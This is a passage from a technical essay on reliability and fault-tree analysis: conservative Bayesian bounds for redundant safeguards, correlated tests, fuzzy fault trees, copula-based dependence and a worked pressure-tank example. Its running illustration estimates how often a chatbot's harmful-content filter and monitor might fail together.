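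For example, an assessor might say only that a failure rate is at most 0.001 with 90 per cent confidence. The worst prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at 0.001 and the other 10 per cent at 1, meaning the system always fails. The expected failure rate is then 0.1009. One successful test rules out a rate of 1, so the worst prior changes after that test.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, apply the method to event-level dependence. They had met engineers who needed a failure probability of one in a million from a protection system with two redundant safeguards, or channels. The engineers claimed 0.0001 for one channel and 0.01 for the other, and argued that both figures were cautious enough for their product to be a safe estimate even if the failures were somewhat dependent. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that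 this argument uses pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about how they behave together, without measuring either.

They ask the assessor for one more number, the confidence that the failures are "not worse than independent", so that the joint probability is no higher than the product. If the channel probabilities are known and the assessor's doubt is *d*, the worst prior gives

expected joint probability = (1 − d) × product + d × probability for the better channel

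For the engineers' system, a doubt of 1 per cent would double the estimate, from one to two in a million. A doubt of 10 per cent would raise it to 11 in a million.

Clean tests of the whole system reduce the doubt. In Littlewood and Povyakalo's own example, each channel fails with probability 0.001 and the assessor has a doubt of 10 per cent:

| | Before testing | After 2,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
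| Doubt that failures are no worse than independent | 10% | 3.65% |
| Joint probability in the bad case | 0.001 | 0.00054 |
| Expected joint probability | 0.0001 | 0.0000206 |

The bad case moves from 0.001 to 0.00054 because a system with a rate of 0.001 would get through 2,000 demands only 14 per cent of the time. A slightly better system is more likely to produce the clean record, so it weakens the conclusion more. The final figure is still 20 times the product, but it is about one-fiftieth of the Fréchet bound of 0.001. Testing the system with no knowledge of its channels gives a weaker 99 per cent bound of 0.00265.

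Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that their result is conservative only for the expected value. The worst prior assigns zero probability to rates above 0.00054, which many assessors would find too optimistic. The method also depends heavily on the assessor's initial doubt. A company could hardly defend 90 per cent confidence for a filter and a monitor built on the same base model.

### When the tests depend on each other

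The calculations so far treat the trials as independent, but test authors often write many variants of one attack. If 3,000 prompts are based on 100 originals, and the 30 variants of each original always have the same outcome, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trials. The 95 per cent upper bound after a clean record is then 0.03 instead of 0.001.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be correlated. Its model has two unknowns, the failure rate *x* and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals *x*, successive tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures cluster. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a million passed tests provide no more evidence than one.

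The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε, and a doubt *d* that the tests are positively dependent. Provided *d* is no more than 1 − θ, the lowest justifiable confidence that the rate is below a required bound *b*, after *n* clean tests, is very nearly

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − d)(1 − b)ⁿ + d(1 − b)]

The last term in the denominator doesn't shrink as *n* grows. It represents a system that is just worse than the bound and whose tests all have the same outcome.

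Salako and Zhao's nuclear example is a reactor protection system simple enough that it might contain no faults. The assessor is 70 per cent confident that it has none, so ε is zero, and wants to show that its probability of failure per demand is below 0.0001. The table applies their formula to this system and to one whose target is 0.00001, with an invented doubt of 1 per cent.

| Clean tests | Target 0.00001, no doubt | Target 0.00001, 1% doubt | Possibly fault-free, 1% doubt |
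|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| 50,000 | 99.5% | 97% | 98% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 99% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 32% | 99% |

In the third column, confidence rises and then falls sharply, even though every test succeeds. A system with a failure rate of 0.00001 would probably have failed by the 500,000th test, so a clean record suggests that the testing itself may be faulty. The test cases may be too easy, or the software that checks the answers may be missing failures. Confidence in the last column never falls, because a fault-free system would pass any number of tests. It also never reaches 100 per cent, because faulty testing could produce the same clean record, however many tests are run.

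A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a bound. After 100,000 clean tests, Salako and Zhao's 99 per cent bound for a possibly fault-free system is 0.000037 if the tests are certainly independent. For a system that can at best meet a target of 0.00001, it is 0.000047. With 0.35 per cent doubt about independence, the second bound rises to 0.1. This happens because 99 per cent confidence allows only 1 per cent doubt in total, and the clean record has made the pessimistic explanation several times more credible than it was at the start.

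The method allows for a system whose tests all have exactly the same outcome because nothing the assessor has said excludes it, even though such a system may seem implausible. An assessor who checks that the test cases are varied and that the checking software catches deliberately planted failures has grounds for a smaller doubt or for ruling out this extreme case.

For self-driving cars, the required bound is one fatal event per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers in the United States. If miles are independent and no prior beliefs are used, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 million miles without a fatality. Salako and Zhao assume an engineering target 100 times better than the bound. They do not allow for the possibility that the system is perfect, because its software relies on machine learning. As before, doubts about independence eventually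 undermine confidence if no failures occur.

A few failures can help an assessor become confident that a system meets its target. A record with both failures and successes rules out the most pessimistic explanation, that the system's outcomes are all the same, so confidence can eventually approach 100 per cent. This takes many more miles, especially if some of the failures were consecutive. But if the failures were isolated and the assessor began with at least as much confidence in positive dependence as in meeting the target, the justifiable confidence stays at zero however many failure-free miles follow.

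Poor records can make this kind of calculation misleading. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies safety monitors whose logs count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards. It finds that even conservative use of such logs may lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A chatbot operator should therefore record whether a monitor's error blocked a harmless answer or passed a harmful one, since only the second kind of error belongs in the fault tree for harm.

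### A channel that may be perfect

In one special case, an analyst can multiply two small probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) takes its example from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main protection system there runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim the software was fault-free. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

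Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*(A) be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let *q*(B) be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could ever make it fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p(A) × q(B)

The proof is short:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
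3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
4. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
5. Given *p*(A) and *q*(B), these two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

Only the fifth step needs defending. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain it with two urns. One holds a ball for every demand the system could face, black if the demand defeats A. The other holds a ball for every program B's developers might have written, black if the program is imperfect. Drawing a program from the second urn doesn't affect which demand is drawn from the first.

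If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a one in ten chance that B is imperfect, the system fails with probability at most 0.0001. This bound holds however dependent the failures of A and B are, because step 3 already assumes complete overlap. Here *q*(B) is the probability that B is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. If testing shows that B fails once in ten demands, B is certainly imperfect, so *q*(B) is 1 and the bound is 0.001, the same as for A alone.

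With this result, the assessor no longer has to account for dependence between the events, but still does not know *p*(A) or *q*(B) exactly, and a reason to doubt one may be a reason to doubt the other. Seeing A fail, for instance, might suggest that the task is harder than expected and that B's developers also made mistakes. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that both teams worked from a specification so wrong that A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. The expected bound then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, and nearly all of it comes from the shared specification. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, three point estimates are enough for a conservative bound that allows for such dependence. Zhao and colleagues report that later work needs only the assessor's separate beliefs about the two numbers but gives a more conservative bound.

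It is also hard to gather evidence of perfection. A long clean record fits a perfect channel, but it fits a channel with a tiny failure rate just as well, and in the worst case even endless successful tests do not raise confidence in perfection. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, a failure rate below some very small ε. If *q*(B) is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

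P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − q(B)) + p(A) × q(B)

With the same figures and an ε of one in a million, the bound is 0.000101, almost the same as before.

Neither version helps with the chatbot's filter and monitor, because these are trained models that are known to miss requests. Either version could apply to a simpler safeguard, such as a few lines of code that prevent the service from sending any payment above a fixed limit. Developers might prove such code correct and reasonably claim a 90 per cent chance that it is perfect, but the claim would cover only the hazard of payments above that limit.

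## What do fuzzy fault trees do with vague estimates?

For some failures there are no test results, only an expert's judgment that the failure is "unlikely". A fuzzy fault tree can use that judgment by giving each basic event a fuzzy number instead of a single probability. A fuzzy number represents a vague quantity as nested intervals, each with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. According to *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024), Tanaka and colleagues were the first to bring fuzzy sets into fault tree analysis, in 1983, and engineers have produced many variants since.

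### From a word to a fuzzy number

Suppose the company wants to offer its chatbot in a language it has never tested. An expert thinks it "unlikely" that the filter will miss a harmful request in that language and "possible" that the reviewer will approve the harmful answer. The analyst has a table that turns such words into numbers (these are invented):

| Word | Lowest | Most plausible | Highest |
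|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Possible | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each row is a triangular fuzzy number. For "unlikely", membership rises in a straight line from 0 at 0.01 to 1 at 0.02, then falls to 0 at 0.04. A trapezoidal fuzzy number has a flat top, which suits an expert who finds a range of values equally plausible.

The analyst, not the expert, usually chooses the numbers that represent the expert's word. If one expert uses "unlikely" to mean one in 50 and another uses it to mean one in 10,000, the table assigns both the same triangle, so the calculation leaves out their disagreement.

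When several experts answer, a common method is to average their triangles corner by corner. Suppose two experts say "unlikely" about the filter and a third says "possible". The average is (0.023, 0.047, 0.093), so 0.047 has the highest membership. But "unlikely" stops at 0.04 and "possible" starts at 0.05, so all three experts ruled out that value.

Some methods give more weight to experts who agree with each other. If the two who agree get 90 per cent of the weight between them, the average falls to (0.014, 0.028, 0.056). This weighting is reasonable if the third expert was careless, but much less reasonable if the third expert is the only one who speaks the language. An analyst who can't tell which is true should run the tree once with each opinion and report both results.

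### How α-cuts pass through an AND gate

The α-cut of a fuzzy number is the interval of values whose membership is at least α. For "unlikely", the cut runs from 0.01 + 0.01α to 0.04 − 0.02α, so it shrinks from the whole range to the single value 0.02 as α rises from 0 to 1. To pass two fuzzy numbers through an AND gate with the product rule, the analyst takes the cuts at the same level, multiplies the two lower ends, and then multiplies the two upper ends:

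| Level α | Filter fails | Reviewer fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (whole range) | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.0005 to 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 to 0.03 | 0.075 to 0.15 | 0.0011 to 0.0045 |
| 1 (peak) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The result peaks at 0.002 and ranges from 0.0005 to 0.008, but its sides are curved, so it is no longer a triangle. A triangle with the same corners would run from 0.00125 to 0.005 at the middle level. Many older methods redraw the result as a triangle anyway, because triangles are easy to store and multiply. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) reports that such approximations generally overestimate the probability of the top event. Overestimating is cautious, but there is no guaranteed limit on the size of the error.

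Decision-makers often want one number, so the analyst "defuzzifies" the result. A standard method is to take the centroid, the point where the shape under the membership curve would balance. For a triangle, this is the average of the three corners, which gives 0.023 for the filter and 0.117 for the reviewer.

The result depends on when the analyst defuzzifies. Defuzzifying the inputs and then multiplying them gives 0.0027, while multiplying the fuzzy numbers and then taking the centroid of the product gives 0.0033. The fuzzy product peaks at 0.002. All three figures assume that the failures are independent, and a report that gives only one of them should name the method.

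A widely studied approach is to defuzzify the estimates before calculating with them. Dang and colleagues object that this uses fuzzy numbers only to turn opinions into probabilities, so the final figure comes with no indication of how uncertain it is.

### The AND rule is an assumption about dependence

Fuzzy logic has several rules for "and", called triangular norms or t-norms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Triangular norm* lists four basic ones, including the product, the minimum and the Łukasiewicz rule, and pairs each with a matching rule for "or". The table applies these three to the filter and the reviewer, and adds a Frank copula with a Kendall's τ of 0.5. Each result gives the lowest value, the peak and the highest value.

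| AND rule | What it assumes about the failures | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz: max(0, a + b − 1) | They overlap as little as possible | 0, 0, 0 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.24 |
| Product: ab | They are independent | 0.0005, 0.002, 0.008 | 0.060, 0.118, 0.232 |
| Frank copula, τ = 0.5 | They overlap partly | 0.0024, 0.0085, 0.026 | 0.058, 0.112, 0.214 |
| Minimum: min(a, b) | They overlap as much as possible | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |

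The Łukasiewicz rule is the lower Fréchet bound and the minimum is the upper one. An analyst who picks the minimum because it is the traditional "and" of fuzzy logic therefore assumes that the reviewer fails on every request the filter misses, while picking the Łukasiewicz rule assumes that the two never fail together. The expert's words support neither assumption, and the software may present the choice as a technical setting.

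The product gives a probability of at most 0.008 that both safeguards fail, while the minimum gives at least 0.01, so the two ranges do not overlap. Even a wide fuzzy range covers only uncertainty about each safeguard's own failure probability, not dependence between the failures.

An AND rule that gives a higher probability is paired with an OR rule that gives a lower one. The minimum is paired with the maximum, which gives the lowest probability of at least one failure, so a tree that uses this pair throughout is cautious at its AND gates and optimistic at its OR gates. An analyst who knows nothing about dependence and wants to be cautious everywhere would have to mix the pairs, using the minimum at AND gates and the Łukasiewicz OR rule, min(1, a + b), at OR gates.

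Resconi and Kovalerchuk (2017), in *Copula as a Bridge Between Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic*, go further and argue that copulas and marginal probabilities together cover the t-norms of fuzzy logic. This is true of the rules in the table but not of the fourth basic rule, the drastic t-norm, which gives zero unless one of the inputs is 1. Two failures that each have probability 0.9 must coincide at least 80 per cent of the time, but the drastic rule gives them a joint probability of zero.

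### An exact algorithm for fuzzy fault trees

Dang and colleagues complain that earlier work on fuzzy fault trees often left the fuzzy probability of the top event undefined or defined it ad hoc. They define it with Zadeh's extension principle, the usual way to apply an ordinary formula to fuzzy inputs. To find the membership of a possible top-event probability *y*:

1. List every combination of basic-event probabilities that would make the top-event probability equal to *y*.
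2. Give each combination the membership of its least plausible member.
3. Give *y* the membership of the most plausible combination.

In one example, a road trip fails if both the phone and the car fail, and the car fails if its engine or battery fails. The two car parts have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, so the car's failure probability is 0.46. The phone's is either 0.8 (membership 1) or 0.5 (membership 0.7). The trip's failure probability is therefore either 0.368 (membership 1) or 0.23 (membership 0.7).

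Listing every combination quickly becomes impossible, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of basic events. The α-cuts avoid this. In a fault tree made of AND and OR gates, raising the probability of a basic event never lowers the probability of the top event. The lowest top-event probability at any level must therefore come from the lower ends of all the cuts, and the highest from the upper ends. The algorithm is as follows:

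1. Choose a number of levels, for example ten.
2. At each level, give every basic event the lower end of its α-cut and solve the tree with any ordinary fault tree program.
3. Do the same with the upper ends.
4. The two answers are the ends of the top event's α-cut at that level.

Ten levels need 20 ordinary runs. The method requires only that the inputs' α-cuts be closed intervals, as they are for all the usual shapes. Dang and colleagues prove that it gives the exact cut at each level it calculates, even if a basic event appears several times in the tree. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) gave an earlier, bottom-up algorithm that works through the gates in turn, but gate-by-gate calculation gives wrong results when branches share an event.

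Suppose experts estimate that the chatbot's shared base model misreads a request with probability (0.005, 0.01, 0.03), and that the filter and the monitor each miss one for other reasons with probability (0.02, 0.04, 0.08). Multiplying the two branches as if they shared nothing gives (0.0006, 0.0025, 0.0116) for "both miss". Solving the whole tree at each level gives the correct result, (0.0054, 0.0116, 0.0362), whose peak is as high as the top value of the incorrect one.

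The new method is fast. For trees without repeated events, Dang and colleagues joined ten published fault trees at random into larger ones, with up to about 1,000 events and gates. The largest took about a second, and the time grew in proportion to the size of the tree. For trees with repeated events, they ran an existing program called Storm on 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 events and gates. Each tree took less than three seconds, using ten levels and a triangle from 80 to 120 per cent of each basic event's original probability.

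Those triangles are much narrower than the ones built from experts' words. The highest value of "unlikely" is four times the lowest, so the highest probability for a minimal cut set of three "unlikely" failures is 64 times the lowest, even if the failures are independent. Even with narrow, symmetric triangles, the top event's fuzzy probability was clearly skewed in the one tree that the paper plots.

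Dang and colleagues assume throughout that the basic events are independent, following the usual convention that the gates capture all the dependence. The example above captures it by giving the base model its own event. If the analyst had left that event out, the fuzzy output would have looked just as thorough.

### What does a membership of 0.5 mean?

The usual objection to fuzzy estimates is that a degree of membership has no agreed meaning in terms of probability. Dang and colleagues say that a value's degree of membership in "approximately 0.3" can measure either how closely the value resembles 0.3 or how far we trust that the quantity equals that value. Under either reading, a company still wouldn't know what to do if a harmful-answer rate above its limit had membership 0.4. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues similarly complain that the interpretation of the fuzzy AND rules is often unclear.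 Their own correlated AND gate returns the probability that both events occur.

Possibility theory, which uses fuzzy numbers to bound probabilities, gives α-cuts a probabilistic meaning. Gray, Hose and colleagues (2021), in *Dependent Possibilistic Arithmetic Using Copulas*, read an α-cut as an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. On this reading, the expert who says "unlikely" is at least 50 per cent sure that the filter's miss rate lies between 0.015 and 0.03, and at least 90 per cent sure that it lies between 0.011 and 0.038. The fuzzy number then represents a set of probability distributions, and an analyst can convert it into a probability box.

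I think this reply succeeds, but it requires the analyst to ask the expert for intervals with those probabilities, which users of fuzzy fault trees often don't do. An analyst who takes a triangle from a table of words can't give it that meaning afterwards. The triangle also rules out any miss rate above 0.04, which few people mean by "unlikely".

Second, Zadeh's principle combines the estimates by taking the minimum of their membership degrees, which is a different step from taking the minimum of the probabilities at an AND gate. Gray and colleagues find that using the minimum membership degree corresponds to perfect dependence between the estimates, although they do not fully prove this. Under perfect dependence, if the filter's true rate is near the top of its range, so is the reviewer's. The algorithm in the 2025 paper therefore treats the events as independent but the estimates of their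 probabilities as completely dependent.

This is plausible if one optimistic expert supplied every number. Otherwise, the result can claim more certainty than the inputs justify. Suppose the analyst is at least 90 per cent sure of each of two intervals and multiplies their ends. The probability that the resulting interval contains the true product is at least:

- 90 per cent if the two estimates are perfectly dependent
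- 81 per cent if they are independent (0.9 × 0.9)
- 80 per cent if their dependence is unknown, because each can be wrong on a different 10 per cent of occasions

With ten basic events, the guarantee falls to 35 per cent if the estimates are independent and to zero if their dependence is unknown. These are minimums, and the true probability may be much higher because errors in different estimates can cancel out. Still, they explain why researchers have found the classical fuzzy calculation inconsistent with probability theory in most circumstances, as Gray and colleagues report.

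For the filter and the reviewer, this correction hardly changes the upper limit that a safety case would use. At 95 per cent, the limit is 0.0076 if the estimates are perfectly dependent and 0.0078 if their dependence is unknown, because the triangles allow no value above 0.008. Assuming that the failures overlap as much as possible, rather than that they are independent, raises the highest value from 0.008 to 0.04.

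Gray and colleagues also compare fuzzy numbers with probability boxes as ways to summarise more complicated evidence. Probability boxes give tight bounds in the tails of a distribution and fuzzy numbers give them in the centre, so using both gives tighter results than either alone. If an analyst has to pick one, the probability box is the better choice for a safety claim, which is usually about the upper tail, for example that the failure rate is unlikely to exceed some limit.

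### Adding dependence to vague inputs

Several engineers have tried to handle vague probabilities and dependent events together. Some combined fuzzy likelihoods with a Frank copula and the Fréchet bounds in fault trees, which they tested on two contaminations of drinking water in Canada, at Walkerton, Ontario, and North Battleford, Saskatchewan. *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis* (Ferdous, Khan and colleagues, 2011) addresses the assumptions that likelihoods are known and events are independent in industrial process plants.

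Yazdi and Kabir, in *Fuzzy evidence theory and Bayesian networks for process systems risk analysis*, distinguish data uncertainty, which comes from the lack of exact probabilities, from model uncertainty, which comes from assuming independence. They represent expert opinion with fuzzy sets and evidence theory, and the structure of the system with a Bayesian network. Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, lets an expert assign weight to a range of values without specifying how that weight is distributed within the range. For example, an expert could put a weight of 0.7 on "between 0.01 and 0.02" and 0.3 on "between 0.01 and 0.04". When the ranges are nested, as they are here, the result is equivalent to a fuzzy number with a stepped outline.

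These methods keep the vague inputs separate from the dependence, which needs evidence of its own. The α-cut method makes the dependence easy to add, because it works for any continuous formula whose output never falls when an input rises. The correlated AND gate meets that condition. If experts judge the failure correlation between the filter and the reviewer to be (0, 0.1, 0.3), the analyst can treat it as a third fuzzy input:

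- lowest: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005
- peak: 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.1 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0062
- highest: 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.032

The peak is three times the 0.002 that independence gives, and the highest value is four times the earlier one. The beta-factor formula also works with fuzzy inputs, as long as each component's failure probability is below 0.5. For two identical components with failure probability (0.01, 0.02, 0.04) and a β of (0.05, 0.1, 0.2), it gives a joint failure probability of (0.0006, 0.0023, 0.0090).

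People are probably worse at judging a correlation than a failure rate, so correlation estimates should have wide ranges. Experts may find it easier to answer a concrete question, such as "If the filter has just missed a request, how likely is the reviewer to approve the answer?" Multiplying the expert's estimate by the filter's miss rate gives the probability that both fail.

### Checking fuzzy estimates against recorded failures

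A fast and exact algorithm can still produce a wrong estimate if the experts are wrong. Dang and colleagues measured running time in their experiments, so the results don't show whether fuzzy estimates match actual failure rates. They call a critical comparison with other ways of handling uncertainty the most important open problem.

The probabilistic reading of α-cuts makes such a check possible. Suppose experts give triangles for 20 components whose failure rates later become known. The true rate should lie inside the 0.5-cut for at least half of them. If it does so for only four, the experts were overconfident, because well-calibrated experts with independent errors would do that badly in fewer than one in 100 such checks.

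The failure records must also be long enough to show whether the expert's range is too wide or too narrow. A record of two failures in 100 trials is too short, because its 95 per cent interval, from 0.002 to 0.070, contains the expert's whole range for "unlikely". Twenty failures in 1,000 trials narrow the interval to between 0.012 and 0.031.

To test the AND rule, the company needs a record of joint failures, because checking the separate estimates doesn't show whether the rule combines them correctly. If the filter and the reviewer fail at the peak rates of 0.02 and 0.1, the product rule predicts about 2 joint failures in 1,000 harmful requests, and the minimum rule predicts about 20.

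## How much does dependence change the result for a whole fault tree?

Dependence can make the probability at one AND gate thousands of times higher but change the top event's probability much less, because other failures may cause the top event by themselves. The standard example is a pressure tank that Vesely and colleagues used to teach fault trees in 1981. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) recalculated the tank's fault tree under several assumptions about dependence. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues recalculated it again in 2022 with their correlated AND gate.

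### How the tank can rupture

A pump takes 60 seconds to fill the tank. At full pressure, a pressure switch opens, which makes relay K2 open and cut the power to the pump. If the pressure switch sticks closed, a timer relay should open after 60 seconds of continuous power, which releases a second relay, K1, and shuts the system down. The handbook assumes that the tank always ruptures if the pump runs for more than 60 seconds.

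- **E1: the tank ruptures** (OR gate)
  - T: the tank fails at a pressure it should withstand
  - E2: the pump runs too long (OR gate)
    - K2: relay K2 sticks closed
    - E3: relay K2 keeps receiving power (AND gate)
      - S: the pressure switch sticks closed
      - E4: the emergency shutdown fails (OR gate)
        - S1: the start switch sticks closed
        - E5: the timer circuit doesn't cut the power (OR gate)
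          - K1: relay K1 sticks closed
          - R: the timer relay sticks closed

The minimal cut sets are {T}, {K2}, {S, S1}, {S, K1} and {S, R}. The table gives the six failure probabilities per million demands, so 30 means 3 × 10⁻⁵. The single estimates come from the handbook, and both later analyses use the same intervals.

| Component | Single estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| T: tank | 5 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
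| K2: relay | 30 | 25 to 35 |
| S: pressure switch | 100 | 50 to 150 |
| S1: start switch | 30 | 25 to 35 |
| K1: relay | 30 | 25 to 35 |
| R: timer relay | 100 | 50 to 150 |

These probabilities are so small that we can add them at an OR gate with independent inputs. With the single estimates, E5 is 30 + 100 = 130 and E4 is 130 + 30 = 160. The AND gate then gives 100 × 160 / 1,000,000 = 0.016, so E2 is 30.016 and E1 is 35.016. Vesely and colleagues give 34 for E1, but their cut sets add up to 35, the figure that Ferson and colleagues report. K2 accounts for 86 per cent of the total, T for 14 per cent, and the three pairs for less than 0.1 per cent.

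### Three assumptions about dependence

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues solve the tree with independence at every gate, with unknown dependence at every gate, and with a mixture. The mixture largely follows Ferson and colleagues, who imagine an analyst with a different amount of knowledge about each gate:

- E5: K1 and R overlap as much as possible.
- E4: the correlation between S1 and E5 is between −0.2 and 0.2.
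- E3: the correlation between S and E4 is 0.15.
- E2: nothing is known about how K2 and E3 depend on each other.
- E1: T is independent of everything else.

The next table shows the calculation up the tree using the upper end of each interval, again per million demands. The last row gives the full range for the top event.

| Gate | Independence | Mixed dependence | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
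| E5: K1 or R | 185 | 150 | 185 |
| E4: S1 or E5 | 220 | 185 | 220 |
| E3: S and E4 | 0.033 | 25 | 150 |
| E2: K2 or E3 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 185 |
| E1: T or E2 | 40.5 | 65.5 | 190.5 |
| **Range for E1** | **29.5 to 40.5** | **29.5 to 65.5** | **25 to 190.5** |

At the AND gate, assuming independence gives 150 × 220 / 1,000,000 = 0.033. In the mixed case, the correlation formula gives 0.15 × √(150 × 185), which is 25, and the product of the two probabilities adds only 0.03. If nothing is known about dependence, the shutdown could fail every time the pressure switch sticks, so the upper limit is 150, the figure for the switch alone.

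Mixed dependence therefore makes the AND gate's probability about 760 times higher but the top event's only 1.6 times higher. With unknown dependence, the factors are about 4,500 and 4.7. T and K2 can each rupture the tank alone, and together they contribute up to 40.5 per million to the top event's probability, whether or not the other components fail.

### Finding the gate responsible

An analyst can find out which gate matters by assuming independence everywhere and then dropping that assumption for some of the gates:

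| Gates with unknown dependence | Range for E1, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 29.5 to 40.5 |
| The four OR gates | 25 to 40.5 |
| The AND gate | 29.5 to 190.5 |
| All five | 25 to 190.5 |

The AND gate accounts for the whole increase at the upper end. The OR gates affect only the lower end, which falls to 25 if the tank fails at normal pressure only when K2 also sticks.

In a tree with several AND gates, the analyst should also drop the independence assumption at more than one gate at a time. Suppose three safeguards each fail with probability 0.01. One AND gate joins the first two, and a second joins the output of that gate to the third safeguard. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a million. Dropping the assumption at either gate alone raises the upper limit to one in 10,000, but dropping it at both raises the limit to one in 100.

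### Two different correlations of 0.15

Ferson and colleagues also set a correlation of 0.15 at the AND gate, and their mixed case uses the same six intervals. But their range for the top event is only 29 to 41 per million, while Miralles-Dolz and colleagues get an upper end of 65.5 per million.

Nearly all of the gap comes from two different uses of the number 0.15. Ferson and colleagues use it to set the strength of a Frank copula, which gives two rare failures a joint probability only a small multiple of the product of their individual probabilities. With the single estimates, their result for the top event lies between 34.99 and 35.04, so the AND gate contributes at most about 0.04. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues use 0.15 as the failure correlation φ. With the same single estimates and mixed dependence at the other gates, the AND gate would contribute about 17, roughly 400 times as much.

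The difference is easier to judge as a conditional probability. With a φ of 0.15, the shutdown fails about one time in six when the pressure switch has stuck. With the Frank copula, it fails at most about one time in 2,500. An engineer who knows the equipment may be able to judge which figure is closer to the truth, but probably not whether "a correlation of 0.15" should refer to a Frank copula.

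Ferson and colleagues conclude that assuming independence has a rather small effect in their mixed case. They then replace the Frank copula at the AND gate with the Fréchet bounds, and the range widens to between 35 and 135. They therefore argue that analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default, rather than independence. I think this is the right starting point, because the analyst can see from the wide range which gate needs attention. Most decisions still can't be settled from the range until someone finds evidence about that gate.

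### Does the tank meet its requirement?

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues suppose a requirement that the tank rupture on no more than 100 demands per million, a probability of 10⁻⁴. With interval inputs, the tank meets this requirement under independence and under mixed dependence, where the upper bounds are 40.5 and 65.5 ruptures per million demands. Under unknown dependence the range is 25 to 190.5, so the tank might meet the requirement or miss it.

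In a second version, the three relays have confidence boxes based on a limited number of tests, while the tank and the two switches keep their intervals. The top event's failure probability then has a probability box, from which Miralles-Dolz and colleagues read off how likely the tank is to meet the requirement:

| Assumption | Probability that the tank meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| Independence | 0.969 to 1 |
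| Mixed dependence | 0.88 to 1 |
| Unknown dependence | 0 to 1 |

Under independence, the possible shortfall of 3.1 per cent comes almost entirely from K2. The tank contributes at most 5.5 per million and the AND gate very little, so the system would miss its target only if K2 stuck in more than about 94 of every million demands. More tests of K2 would therefore help.

When the dependence is unknown, the calculation gives a range from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. At 100 per million, one edge of the probability box is at 0 and the other is at 1. In the worst case, the shutdown fails whenever the pressure switch sticks, which can happen on up to 150 demands per million. In the best case, the two failures never coincide. This range doesn't mean that the tank is unsafe, or that it has an even chance of meeting the requirement.

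More relay tests alone probably wouldn't fix this, because the interval version already assumes fairly precise probabilities for the relays and its range still includes values above and below 100. If the limit were looser, at 200 per million, the interval version would show that the tank meets it under any dependence.

These three cases vary only the dependence between the events. The estimates could also be dependent. For example, if one faulty test rig supplied the data for all three relays, all three estimates could be too low.

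### What evidence would narrow the range?

Evidence about the OR gates would not be enough. Even if an engineer proved that the failures at all four gates overlap as much as possible, the upper end in the interval version would fall only from 190.5 to 150 per million.

At the AND gate, a modest amount of knowledge would do. T and K2 use up at most 40.5 of the permitted 100, which leaves 59.5 for the AND gate. Since the pressure switch sticks on at most 150 demands per million, the tank meets its requirement as long as

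P(shutdown fails | pressure switch has stuck) ≤ 59.5 / 150 = 0.40

The emergency shutdown has to work at least 60 per cent of the time when the switch has stuck. If the two failures were independent, it would fail only about once in 5,000 such cases, so the requirement allows a lot of dependence, up to a φ of about 0.33.

Six stuck switches, each followed by a successful shutdown, would be enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence if the cases were independent. At 100 stuck switches per million demands, collecting six would take about 60,000 demands, which is feasible for an operator with many tanks. Showing directly that the system meets the requirement would take about 30,000 demands without a rupture. But a system that ruptures on 35 demands per million would complete 30,000 without a rupture only about one time in three, and each failed attempt would destroy a tank.

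The six cases have to come from pressure switches that stuck in service, because whatever made them stick, such as heat or corrosion, might have damaged the timer relay as well. Holding the switch closed on a healthy system and checking whether the timer stops the pump would mostly measure how often the shutdown fails in general.

### Changing the design instead

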